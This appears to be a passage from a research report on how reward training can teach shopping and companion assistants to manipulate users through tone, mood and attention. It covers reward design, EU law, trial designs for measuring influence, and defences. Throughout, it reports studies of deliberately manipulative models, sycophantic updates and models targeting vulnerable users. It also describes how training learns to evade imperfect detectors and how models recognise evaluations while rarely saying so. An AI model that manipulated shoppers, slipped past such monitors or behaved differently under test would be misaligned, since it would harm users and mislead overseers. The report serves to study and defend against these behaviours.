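OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on the Sunday after the launch to reduce the flattery quickly, and began restoring the previous version the next day. Instructions, like training, can make an assistant more or less flattering, so outsiders can't tell from a chatbot's flattery alone that training caused it.

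### Assistants that sell

There is less evidence about shopping assistants than about feeds or companions. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although some had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" or a "last resort". They point out that in a conversation the same model answers the shopper's question, selects which products to mention and writes their descriptions. A search page separates the results from the adverts.

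The steering in the bookshop experiment came from prompting, not training. There seems to be no published study of what a conversational assistant learns when a company rewards it for sales to real shoppers. The advertising model in *RELATE* comes closer because its reward includes purchases, but it writes advertisements and doesn't hold conversations, so it can't build rapport with a shopper before mentioning a product.

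## Choosing a reward and its limits

Before training starts, a company that wants to reward a shopping assistant for sales has to decide which kinds of influence to rule out, which response to reward and what to penalise.

### Four tests for unacceptable influence

People who object to a sales tactic usually complain that the seller hid it, that it bypassed their judgement or worked against their interests, or that they would have rejected it on reflection. These four tests often give different results. The table applies them to an assistant's warm tone, to cheerful music in a shopping app, and to an honest emotional appeal, such as a true account of a child hurt when a pushchair's brakes failed.

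| Test | Warm tone | Cheerful music | Honest emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hidden? | The tone is obvious, but its effect may not be | She hears it, but may not know why it is playing | No |
| Does it bypass her judgement? | Yes, if it makes her more likely to buy | Yes, if it affects what she buys | No, if the danger is real and relevant |
| Is it against her interests? | Only if it sells her something unsuitable | Only if it sells her something unsuitable | Only if it steers her to a worse pushchair |
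| Would she reject it on reflection? | Probably not, unless the assistant is warm only about the expensive model | Some people would | Probably not |

A ban on hidden influence is the easiest to enforce, but it would not prevent most of the effect of pairing, which works mainly on people who notice it. A ban on anything that bypasses judgement would cover pairing, mood and attention, but also much ordinary friendliness.

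A reward based only on the shopper's interests has the opposite fault, because it lets a seller flatter her into buying the safest pushchair. It also requires someone else to decide what is good for her.

The reflection test leaves that decision to her, but her answer depends on when the seller asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak. A shopper who hears about the tactic after paying may therefore defend a purchase she would have cancelled an hour earlier. The paper also describes preferences as layered, from immediate wants to long-term commitments and values. Someone using a companion app at midnight may want another hour of conversation and also want to be a person who gets enough sleep, so the wording of the question could affect which preference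 she reports.

For a shop, reflection before payment is probably the best standard. It allows a friendly assistant and an honest warning about brakes, but not warmth reserved for the expensive model. The other tests take less effort and are still useful as warning signs.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

European law sets a narrower test. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from marketing or using an AI system that relies on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or on methods that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". For the ban to apply, the techniques must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm"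 to her or others.

Guidelines from the European Commission give examples close to two of the routes in this report. They list misdirection (drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another) as a subliminal technique, and background sounds or images that alter mood as a manipulative one. Pairing fits less easily, because showing a pushchair beside a happy family is ordinary advertising. According to *Recital 29*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

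The guidelines also cover outcome training. A system can break the rule without anyone intending it to, for example because it has learned that manipulation earns good ratings from people. The guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely. A company that tested what its assistant had learned would therefore have a better defence than one that rewarded sales without testing.

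The ban's requirement of significant harm excludes most shopping. The Commission considers how many people a practice harms, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. An assistant that persuaded a million parents to overspend by £20 each would probably escape the ban, although it would cost them £20 million. Consumer law has no such threshold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the EU's Court of Justice has found that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. A shop that puts the price where nobody looks is therefore more likely to break that directive than the ban.

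Companion apps are more likely to fall under Article 5's ban. The Commission's examples of potentially serious harm include an app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. The ban does not cover an app that uses a humanlike character to keep people engaged if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says authorities gained the power to enforce it in August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on the later date. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide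 annual turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under Article 5.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what the article means. Most member states consulted for the Commission's 2026 report saw no need yet to change the list of prohibited practices. The Commission thinks the list already covers the most harmful manipulative and addictive designs, and it plans to monitor companion apps closely. A new ban under the Act took effect on 2 December 2026, but it covers AI-generated sexual images, not persuasion.

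### Four responses to reward

A company can obey the law and still train its assistant to sell through charm, so the choice of reward matters more than the law for everyday products. No published experiment seems to have trained the same assistant on all four of the rewards below, so the comparison relies on what is known about how pairing, mood and attention affect people.

| Reward | What it discourages | Cost in data | Main way it fails |
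|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate behaviour, such as a same-day purchase | Slow routes, including repeated pairing and arguments that take time to work | Lowest, since every visit gives a result | It gives full credit for mood and attention displacement |
| Behaviour after a delay, such as a purchase kept for 30 days | Mood and attention displacement, if people undo choices once the effect fades | Results arrive a month late | People keep things they regret buying |
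| Satisfaction after use | Any route that sells unsuitable products, including lies | Few buyers answer surveys | Charm can raise the rating too |
| A choice the person still endorses once told how the assistant influenced it | All three routes, as far as telling people undoes the effect | Highest, since the company has to explain the influence and ask again | People defend choices they have already made |

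In the earlier example, affective messages raise purchases by 2 percentage points and, with β at 0.01, grow from 5% to 28% of the assistant's output. If half of the extra buyers return the pushchair within 30 days and everyone else keeps theirs, rewarding only kept purchases reduces the advantage to 1 point and the trained share to about 13%. That is a clear improvement, but the share of affective messages still more than doubles. The result also depends on returns being easy. If the same assistant handles returns, it could earn more reward by making them awkward.

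A reward based on everything a customer does over a year, rather than on one purchase checked after a month, can give the system a reason to change the customer. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two simulated recommenders, one trained for immediate engagement and the other for engagement over time. The long-term system scored higher on engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when its recommendations were judged by the tastes users had at the start, it scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-term system. It had moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement, so the result shows that long-term rewards can encourage manipulation but not how often they do.

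A reward based on satisfaction after use depends partly on whether the pushchair's brakes work, but it yields few ratings. If 5% of visitors buy a pushchair and 10% of buyers answer a survey three months later, the company gets one rating for every 200 visitors, and the people who answer may be unusually pleased or unusually angry. The assistant could also raise the average by selling only to people who are easy to please. Asking some non-buyers whether they found what they needed would help to prevent this.

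Satisfaction is a worse guide for products that people use for companionship. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who fell in love with an AI character, chatted with it for hours without a break and felt he was becoming addicted. He also enjoyed talking to it more than talking to 99% of people. If surveyed during those weeks, he might have given it a perfect score, even though he later described the experience as having his mind hacked.

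Asking people again after telling them about the influence comes closest to the reflection test. For one purchase in 50, chosen at random, the shop could pause before payment and show the shopper the tactics the assistant had used, the full price and two rival pushchairs, then ask whether they still wanted to buy. If 5% of visitors reach payment, the shop gets one answer per 1,000 visitors, but it can train a reward model on those answers and use it to score the other conversations.

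The notice would work well against a hidden price because it shows the price. It may do less about a good mood, which in Schwarz and Clore's small experiments kept its influence after people learned its source. The shop also can't disclose a tactic it hasn't noticed. Someone other than the assistant should write the notice, since an assistant rewarded for the answers would learn to write a reassuring one.

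A sensible compromise for a shop is to reward purchases that people keep, and use the smaller sample of informed choices to check whether that reward is starting to favour charm. Where the company knows what the shopper needs, it can instead reward how well the product meets that need, as in *ShopSimulator*, and avoid rewarding persuasion at all.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Even a good reward leaves some credit for unwanted influence, so researchers have also proposed changing how the system earns it. Carroll and colleagues want developers to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. Their method has four steps:

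1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
2. Train a model on the records to infer each person's preferences and predict how they will change.
3. Simulate the same people using the new recommender, one choice at a time.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes the developer has reason to trust.

The researchers used two standards for safety. One was the preferences people started with. The other was the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Training then maximises the total over time of

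*V*_now + ν₁ × *V*_start + ν₂ × *V*_random,

where each *V* is the value of the chosen item according to one set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe standards count.

Suppose months of glossy recommendations have given a parent expensive tastes. A luxury pushchair scores 8 by her current tastes, 2 by her original tastes, and 3 by the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations. A plain one scores 6, 6 and 5. A system rewarded only for satisfying her current tastes recommends the luxury model. If all three scores count equally, the plain one wins by 17 to 13, and the system gains less from giving her expensive tastes.

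In the simulation, this change raised the long-term recommender's score by users' original tastes from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%, which many companies would find hard to accept. The method also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the simulated users. However, the learned model overestimated the combined score of a recommender trained without the penalty, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised system well ahead, so it was more reliable for comparing systems than for judging one alone.

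The method needs a correct account of how preferences lead to choices, and past data varied enough to predict how people would respond to an unfamiliar recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways than their simulated users' preferences do.

Another drawback is that the method measures how far preferences move but not why, so it does not separate argument from other influence. A parent will want different pushchairs after learning that some brakes fail in the rain, but also after seeing a hundred images of happy families. A strict penalty on preference change would discourage the assistant from informing her as well as from charming her. The model also infers preferences from choices, so if she buys an expensive pushchair because the price was hidden, it could wrongly infer that she now prefers expensive things.

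### Removing the credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach, which can distinguish between the routes by which an action has its effects. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their method rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except effects that pass through the delicate part.

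Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. Their method instead calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path, because it responds to where he is but has no reason to move him.

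In the shop, the developer could treat the shopper's mood as delicate. Suppose that 5% of shoppers buy in their usual mood and 7% buy after the assistant's jokes. The developer would train the assistant on an estimate of how many would have bought if their mood had stayed the same. That estimate is 5% with or without jokes, so the assistant gets no extra reward for joking. It is still rewarded for giving facts about the brakes, because they affect the purchase by changing what the shopper believes. False claims would be rewarded for the same reason, so the developer would need to penalise them separately.

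This removes the reason to joke more but adds no reason to joke less, so affective messages would stay at 5%. Pairing is harder to isolate than mood because it works through liking, which good arguments also change. If the developer treats liking as delicate, the assistant loses credit for changing it through either pairing or good arguments.

The calculation needs a causal diagram, a way to observe or estimate the shopper's mood, and a baseline that the assistant's own actions can't influence. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effect the method requires, so developers have to estimate it in a simulation or make further assumptions.

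Farquhar and colleagues also stress that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that a system with no reason to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Their test on a simulated news recommender did not meet this condition. Their method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but interests still drifted because the simulated users became keener on whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. In a more worrying example, a user's favourite articles also happen to radicalise him, and a recommender that gains nothing from radicalising him would still show him those articles.

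### What an imperfect detector does to the mix

A simpler option is to run a detector on each message and subtract a penalty from the reward when it finds an appeal to feeling. In the same invented example, affective messages start at 5% of output and have an advantage of 2 percentage points, or 0.02 in reward. With β at 0.01 and no penalty, they grow to 28%.

Suppose the penalty is 5 points. The detector catches 60% of affective messages and wrongly flags 5% of arguments. The average reward, measured from what an unflagged argument earns, is then

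affective: 0.02 − 0.60 × 0.05 = −0.01

argument: 0 − 0.05 × 0.05 = −0.0025.

Affective messages are now worse by 0.0075. Dividing by β gives −0.75, so training multiplies their share relative to arguments by e^(−0.75), or about 0.47. Their trained share is

(0.05 × 0.47) ÷ (0.05 × 0.47 + 0.95) ≈ 2%.

Suppose the affective messages are subtler, and the detector catches only 20% of them. Their average reward is then 0.02 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is 0.0125 more than the average for arguments. Training multiplies their share relative to arguments by e^1.25, or about 3.5, and their overall share reaches 16%.

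Real models could produce both obvious and subtle affective messages. If the reference model writes obvious ones 4% of the time and subtle ones 1% of the time, training changes those shares to about 1.9% and 3.5%. The total rises only from 5% to 5.4%, but subtle messages go from a fifth of it to about two-thirds. An auditor using the same detector would flag fewer affective messages and might conclude that the problem had shrunk. Williams and Carroll saw something similar in their booking experiments, where filtering out lies left a model that talked people out of booking.

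The 2% figure also assumes that the detector misses messages at random, so every affective message has a 60% chance of a penalty. Detectors are usually more predictable. If this one always catches the same 60% of affective messages, and its false alarms are just as consistent, training favours the 40% it always misses. The affective share then rises to about 14%, although the detection rate is the same.

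Raising the penalty helps only up to a point. To stop affective messages from spreading, the penalty has to be at least

advantage ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The required penalty is 3.6 points for the obvious messages and 13.3 for the subtle ones. If the detector flags affective messages no more often than arguments, no penalty is large enough. A large penalty also suppresses honest messages that sound emotional. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 30% of truthful warnings about injuries and 5% of other arguments. With a penalty of 13.3 points, training would cut the ratio of those warnings to other arguments to about 4% of its original value, and shoppers would hear less about dangerous brakes.

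### If all communication shapes preferences

Critics of these methods can object that people have no uninfluenced preferences to protect. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form their preferences by interacting with tools, media and one another, and that no system that structures this interaction is neutral. Even the way someone is asked what she wants can change her answer, because people choose differently when they rate options than when they put a price on them. Societies also shape preferences on purpose, through moral education and campaigns against smoking. On this view, a feed of random items is another influence, and a penalty for departing from it protects an arbitrary starting point.

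Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids this objection, which works against a rule that an assistant must never change what people want. The method lets preferences change and only removes the extra reward the system could earn by changing them. Similarly, a teacher inevitably influences her pupils' tastes, but a school could still refuse to pay her a commission on the books they buy.

Carroll and colleagues have a more practical reply. They use two baselines because neither is right by itself, and they intend a large departure from both to be a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation. A developer who leaves out the penalty is still making a value judgement, since ordinary engagement rewards give no weight to any harm from changing someone's preferences.

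Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, that have a sound basis in knowledge and that leave people more capable of running their own lives. These standards would allow an assistant to talk a parent out of choosing a pushchair with bad brakes, but they are much harder to quantify than clicks.

Choosing the baseline is still a moral decision. If a health app is penalised for changing the preferences a smoker had when he signed up, the penalty protects his wish for a cigarette. If he signed up to quit, his stated goal is a better baseline, and he can change it if he changes his mind.

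## Testing a system for influence without argument

A developer who chooses a reward carefully still doesn't know what the assistant learned from it. Reading the assistant's messages helps, but their tone doesn't reliably show how much they influence people, since a plain message beside the right photograph may sell more than a warm one. To measure influence, the developer needs an experiment on people that separates the effect of the assistant's claims from the effect of everything else.

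### Building the four arms

The shop assigns shoppers at random to four groups, which researchers call arms. All four offer the same pushchairs at the same prices.

1. **No influence.** The assistant answers questions about delivery and returns but recommends nothing.
2. **Full output.** Shoppers see exactly what the trained assistant produces.
3. **Claims only.** A second model rewrites each reply in a flat tone before the shopper sees it. It keeps every claim, true or false, removes the compliments, jokes and photographs, and lists the pushchairs in random order.
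4. **Feeling only.** The second model keeps the tone, pictures and order, but replaces the reasons to buy with neutral remarks of similar length, for example about tracking a parcel.

"Feeling only" is shorthand for everything except the claims, so it includes attention displacement. The developer should check the rewriting by having people count the claims and rate the warmth in a sample of replies from each arm. If the flat version lost a quarter of the claims, the developer would attribute to feeling sales that the claims had caused.

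Some content is hard to sort. A true report that a child was hurt when the brakes failed is frightening in any tone, and it belongs in the claims-only arm because the fear fits the facts. A photograph of a happy family contains no claim that shoppers could check, so it belongs with the appeals to feeling. The developer should write down rules for such cases before seeing any results.

The results also depend on the comparison group. In the Google DeepMind trials by Akbulut and colleagues, this group read cards that argued for one side, so the results show how much more a conversation persuades than cards do. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and changed beliefs more than the finance or policy cards did. This may partly explain why the model seemed least persuasive on health. One version of the model strengthened the existing preferences of 50% of people, compared with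 58% for the cards.

Restricting a system is a simpler way to isolate what makes it persuasive than rewriting its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues limited their models to the speed and message length of human debaters, which removed the models' advantage. But a shorter reply has room for fewer claims and fewer kind words, so a limit on length can't show which of the two mattered, whereas rewriting can.

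### What to measure

| Measure | In the shop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Whether the shopper buys the promoted pushchair | It is what the reward counts |
| Opinion | A rating of the pushchair before and after | It shows changes in people who were never going to buy |
| Learning | A short quiz on brakes, weight and full price | It shows whether shoppers know more, or believe something false |
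| Endorsement after disclosure | Whether shoppers still want the pushchair once they know which tactics the assistant used | It shows how much of the effect survives reflection |
| Endorsement after a delay | Whether they have kept it after 30 days and would choose it again | It shows how much survives once a mood has passed |

Measuring people's opinions is a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the eight strategies raised support for a petition by between 0.02 and 0.25 standard deviations. A tester who measured only opinion would have dismissed some of them as nearly useless, although all eight got signatures.

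A quiz is a more reliable measure of learning than the self-reports in those experiments, because people who enjoyed a conversation may overestimate how much they learned from it.

Endorsement should be compared across all shoppers in each arm, not just buyers. Suppose out of every 100 shoppers, 32 buy under full output and 24 still want the pushchair after disclosure. In the no-influence arm, 20 buy and 19 still want it when asked again. The assistant then raises purchases by 12 percentage points, but endorsed purchases by only 5. Comparing the share of buyers who changed their minds would be less informative, because the assistant also changed who became a buyer. The shop should disclose the tactics to a random half of each arm, so it can measure the effect of delay separately in the other half.

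### A worked example

Suppose the four arms give these invented results:

| Arm | Share who buy | Rise over no influence |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 20% | – |
| Claims only | 27% | 7 pp |
| Feeling only | 25% | 5 pp |
| Full output | 32% | 12 pp |

The total effect of 12 points splits neatly into 7 from claims and 5 from feeling. It won't always do so, because claims and feeling can strengthen or weaken each other. The size of this interaction is

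full output − claims only − feeling only + no influence = 32 − 27 − 25 + 20 = 0.

If full output had sold to 36% of shoppers, the interaction would be +4 points, perhaps because cheerful shoppers check claims less carefully. Feeling would then add 5 points without the claims and 9 with them, so no single figure would describe its share of the total. If full output had sold to only 29%, the interaction would be −3, which could happen if claims and feeling both worked on the same easily persuaded shoppers. In either case, the developer should report both values for feeling instead of a single share.

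For an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect of feeling, the developer needs

7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,100

people per arm, or 4,400 altogether. Comparing full output with claims only gives a second estimate of what feeling adds, also 5 points here. A developer who is content with the average of the two estimates needs only about 600 people per arm.

Interactions are much harder to detect. With 1,100 people per arm, the estimate of zero has a margin of error of about 5 points, and reliably detecting a 4-point interaction would take about 3,800 people per arm. The neat split in this example is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

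If feeling turns out to matter, the developer can test whether pairing, mood or attention is responsible by adding arms that remove only the photographs, only the jokes or only the chosen order.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) used part of this design in *Whale You Go Green?*. They assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four talking characters, or no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, imitations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The chatbot and characters all had the same facts about packaging.

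People who talked with any of the characters then picked more sustainable products in a shopping task than people who used the text chatbot or had no conversation. The characters' lead over the chatbot was almost as large as their lead over no conversation, so the same facts in plain text seem to have had very little effect. However, this was a weak test of argument, because every version was instructed to bring up one comparison about refills and give other figures only on request. The study also had no character that gave no facts, so it is unclear whether the face and voice influenced choices by themselves or made people pay more attention to the facts.

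### Whether training caused the influence

The four arms show how an assistant influences people, but not where it learned to do so. The model may have charmed shoppers just as well before anyone rewarded it for sales. To find out, the developer repeats the test with the model as it was before outcome training, using the same instructions and products. These results are again invented:

| | No influence | Claims only | Feeling only | Full output |
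|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before outcome training | 20% | 25% | 21% | 26% |
| After outcome training | 20% | 27% | 25% | 32% |

Training raised the effect of claims from 5 points to 7 and the effect of feeling from 1 point to 5. Two-thirds of the increase therefore came through feeling, though claims still have the larger effect. Detecting the 4-point increase in the effect of feeling requires about 1,700 people in each of the two feeling-only arms.

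The comparison works only if the two models differ in nothing but the reward. For an update that changed several things at once, like OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the developer needs a copy trained on everything except the users' ratings. Outsiders rarely have access to such copies, but they can still use the four arms to show that a companion app or a shopping assistant influences users through feeling. They can't show that training caused this.

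### Why satisfaction scores are not enough

Companies already ask users whether an assistant was helpful, and might hope that manipulated users would complain. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, in which 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The decisions were about shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones.

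The neutral version tried to help. The two manipulative versions had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, shopping | 28% | 61% | 60% |
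| Shifted to a harmful option, personal problems | 13% | 42% | 41% |
| Rating for informativeness out of 10, shopping | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Rating for informativeness out of 10, personal problems | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

The manipulative versions roughly doubled harmful shifts in shopping decisions and tripled them in decisions about personal problems. Ratings of how informative, sound and personalised the advice was did not differ significantly between the versions. With about 40 people per group, the study could have missed a difference of nearly a point, but a company looking at these scores would have had no reason to investigate.

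People's written comments were slightly more informative. In the shopping conversations, 97.5% of people called the neutral version helpful, compared with 79% for the version with tactics, and 29% said without being asked that the version with tactics seemed to be influencing them. In conversations about personal problems, only about one person in ten noticed anything. Asking users whether the assistant seemed to be pushing a particular option would therefore be more useful than asking how satisfied they were, though most would still miss the influence.

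The version given a list of tactics relied heavily on two that do not need argument. In 30% of its shopping replies and 46% of its replies about personal problems, it tried to attach pleasant feelings to the harmful option, for example by asking people to imagine how happy it would make them. It diverted attention from drawbacks in 23% and 14% respectively. Yet the list of tactics did not increase harmful shifts. The version with only a hidden goal may have used similar tactics unprompted, or one-sided claims may have caused most of the shifts in both versions. Testing one version limited to claims and another limited to appeals to feeling would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

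Akbulut and colleagues found the same weakness in ratings with a much larger sample. They told one version of Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics and gave another the same goal without that instruction. In conversations about public policy, the first version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. People rated the two versions almost equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5.

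### Classifiers and simulated users

An easier test is to have software label the assistant's messages. The crudest software counts emotional words, so it would flag an honest warning about an injured child. It would also miss a bland sentence beside a picture of a smiling family, or a price placed at the bottom of the screen, because it ignores pictures and layout.

Language models make better classifiers, but they are less reliable on borderline cases. Akbulut and colleagues used one to look for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version had flagged. People find these cases hard too. When experts labelled a few of them, their agreement with the classifier was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their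 agreement with non-experts was slightly worse than chance.

Even a perfect classifier would measure attempts at influence, not their effect. In the policy conversations, about 40% of people agreed to sign a petition after talking with the version told to manipulate, 39% after talking with the other version, and 34% after reading the cards. The extra tactics made no significant difference to what people did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, though this doesn't prove that the appeals backfired.

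Simulated users make it easy to generate thousands of conversations, but they can change how the assistant behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with a language model playing a participant, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% in one version and from 8.8% to 22.3% in the other. They think this is because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. Simulation is useful for finding tactics to test properly, but it can't replace the human participants in the four arms.

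### Repeated use and vulnerable users

A single session can't show the effect of pairing a brand with pleasant things every day for a month, and it can mislead about the effects of a model's warmth. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 people in the UK talk with a model every weekday for four weeks. They set the model's friendliness at five levels, from cold and formal to eager for a relationship, by directly adjusting its internal activity.

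In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. A one-day test would have overstated how much people enjoy a warm assistant and missed most of their growing attachment to it. People rated the friendlier versions as no more helpful at any stage.

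This method could also help build the feeling-only arm, because a developer could increase warmth in small steps and see when sales change. But the friendlier versions also claimed experiences no model has had, so the adjustment changes some claims as well as the tone.

People drop out of longer tests. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their daily users, but only 287 of the 576 people in the whale experiment came back two months later. If shoppers who dislike flattery leave the full-output arm early, the assistant will seem more welcome than it is. The developer should therefore compare dropout between arms and count everyone's purchases, including those of people who stopped answering questions.

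Averages can also hide harm to a few people, such as the vulnerable 2% whom Williams and Carroll's model learned to target. Suppose an assistant's emotional tactics raise purchases from 20% to 70% among such a group and have no effect on anyone else. The overall purchase rate rises by 1 percentage point, and detecting that rise would take about 26,000 people per arm. But with 1,100 people per arm, each arm would include about 22 vulnerable people, enough to detect the 50-point effect if the developer identified them beforehand, for example by asking about debt or loneliness.

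The developer has to choose these groups before seeing the results. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 groups in their experiments with debaters, and that many tests would produce two or three false alarms on average even if there were no real differences. They found that AI's lead over human persuaders was much larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy than among those who agreed, and somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

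Ethical rules make the most vulnerable people hard to study. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical illness, to avoid causing distress. That was reasonable, but we can learn little from their results about the people a manipulative companion app could hurt most. A company can fill part of this gap after launch by checking whether vulnerable customers return more purchases or complain more often, which doesn't require deliberately exposing anyone to manipulation.

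### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

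These figures don't come from tests of persuasion, and a shopping assistant built on a smaller model may be worse at recognising a test. But invented brands and unusually tidy questions are obvious clues that a conversation is a test. The best protection is to run the trial on the live site, with real customers who have agreed to take part in research. The rewriting happens after the assistant has replied, so the assistant's instructions can be the same in every arm and in ordinary use. The developer can compare how often the assistant uses each tactic in the trial and in everyday conversations. If compliments appear in 8% of replies during the trial and 28% outside it, the trial underestimates how often the assistant ordinarily uses them.

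### What the main institutions test

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, lists five kinds of test. The cheapest checks whether a model refuses requests to manipulate someone. Others rely on simulated users, experts who try to provoke bad behaviour, or records of real conversations. The most expensive is a randomised trial with people. Gausen considers this the best way to measure effects on people, because the same message can affect them differently. The institute's trials have involved nearly 100,000 people and include the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and the month-long study of friendliness.

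| Trials | What they measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, persuasion | Opinions, signatures, donations and self-reported learning | The separate effects of claims and tone |
| UK AI Security Institute, relationships | Enjoyment, attachment, reliance and well-being over a month | The separate effects of a warm tone and of false claims about the AI itself |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Eight manipulative tactics, changes in belief, and willingness to sign, donate, invest or buy | Pictures and voices, repeated use, and companionship |

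DeepMind's list of tactics is poorly suited to testing an assistant that sells through charm. It covers fear, guilt, doubt, blaming outsiders, social pressure, false promises and false urgency, but not compliments, jokes, pleasant associations or the order of options, so an assistant could use all of the last four and score zero. The trials were unusually broad, and results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that sells in several countries should therefore run the four arms in each of them.

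Both institutions mostly test models that they have told to persuade, so their results provide little evidence about what a model would learn from being rewarded for sales or ratings. The institute's 2025 experiments with a reward model come closest to testing this, but they did not separate the effect of tone from the effect of claims.

A question about endorsement would be easy to add. In both the petition experiments and DeepMind's trials, researchers explained the study to participants at the end, and DeepMind also quizzed them to check that they had understood. One more question at that point would show how many people still wanted to sign or donate.
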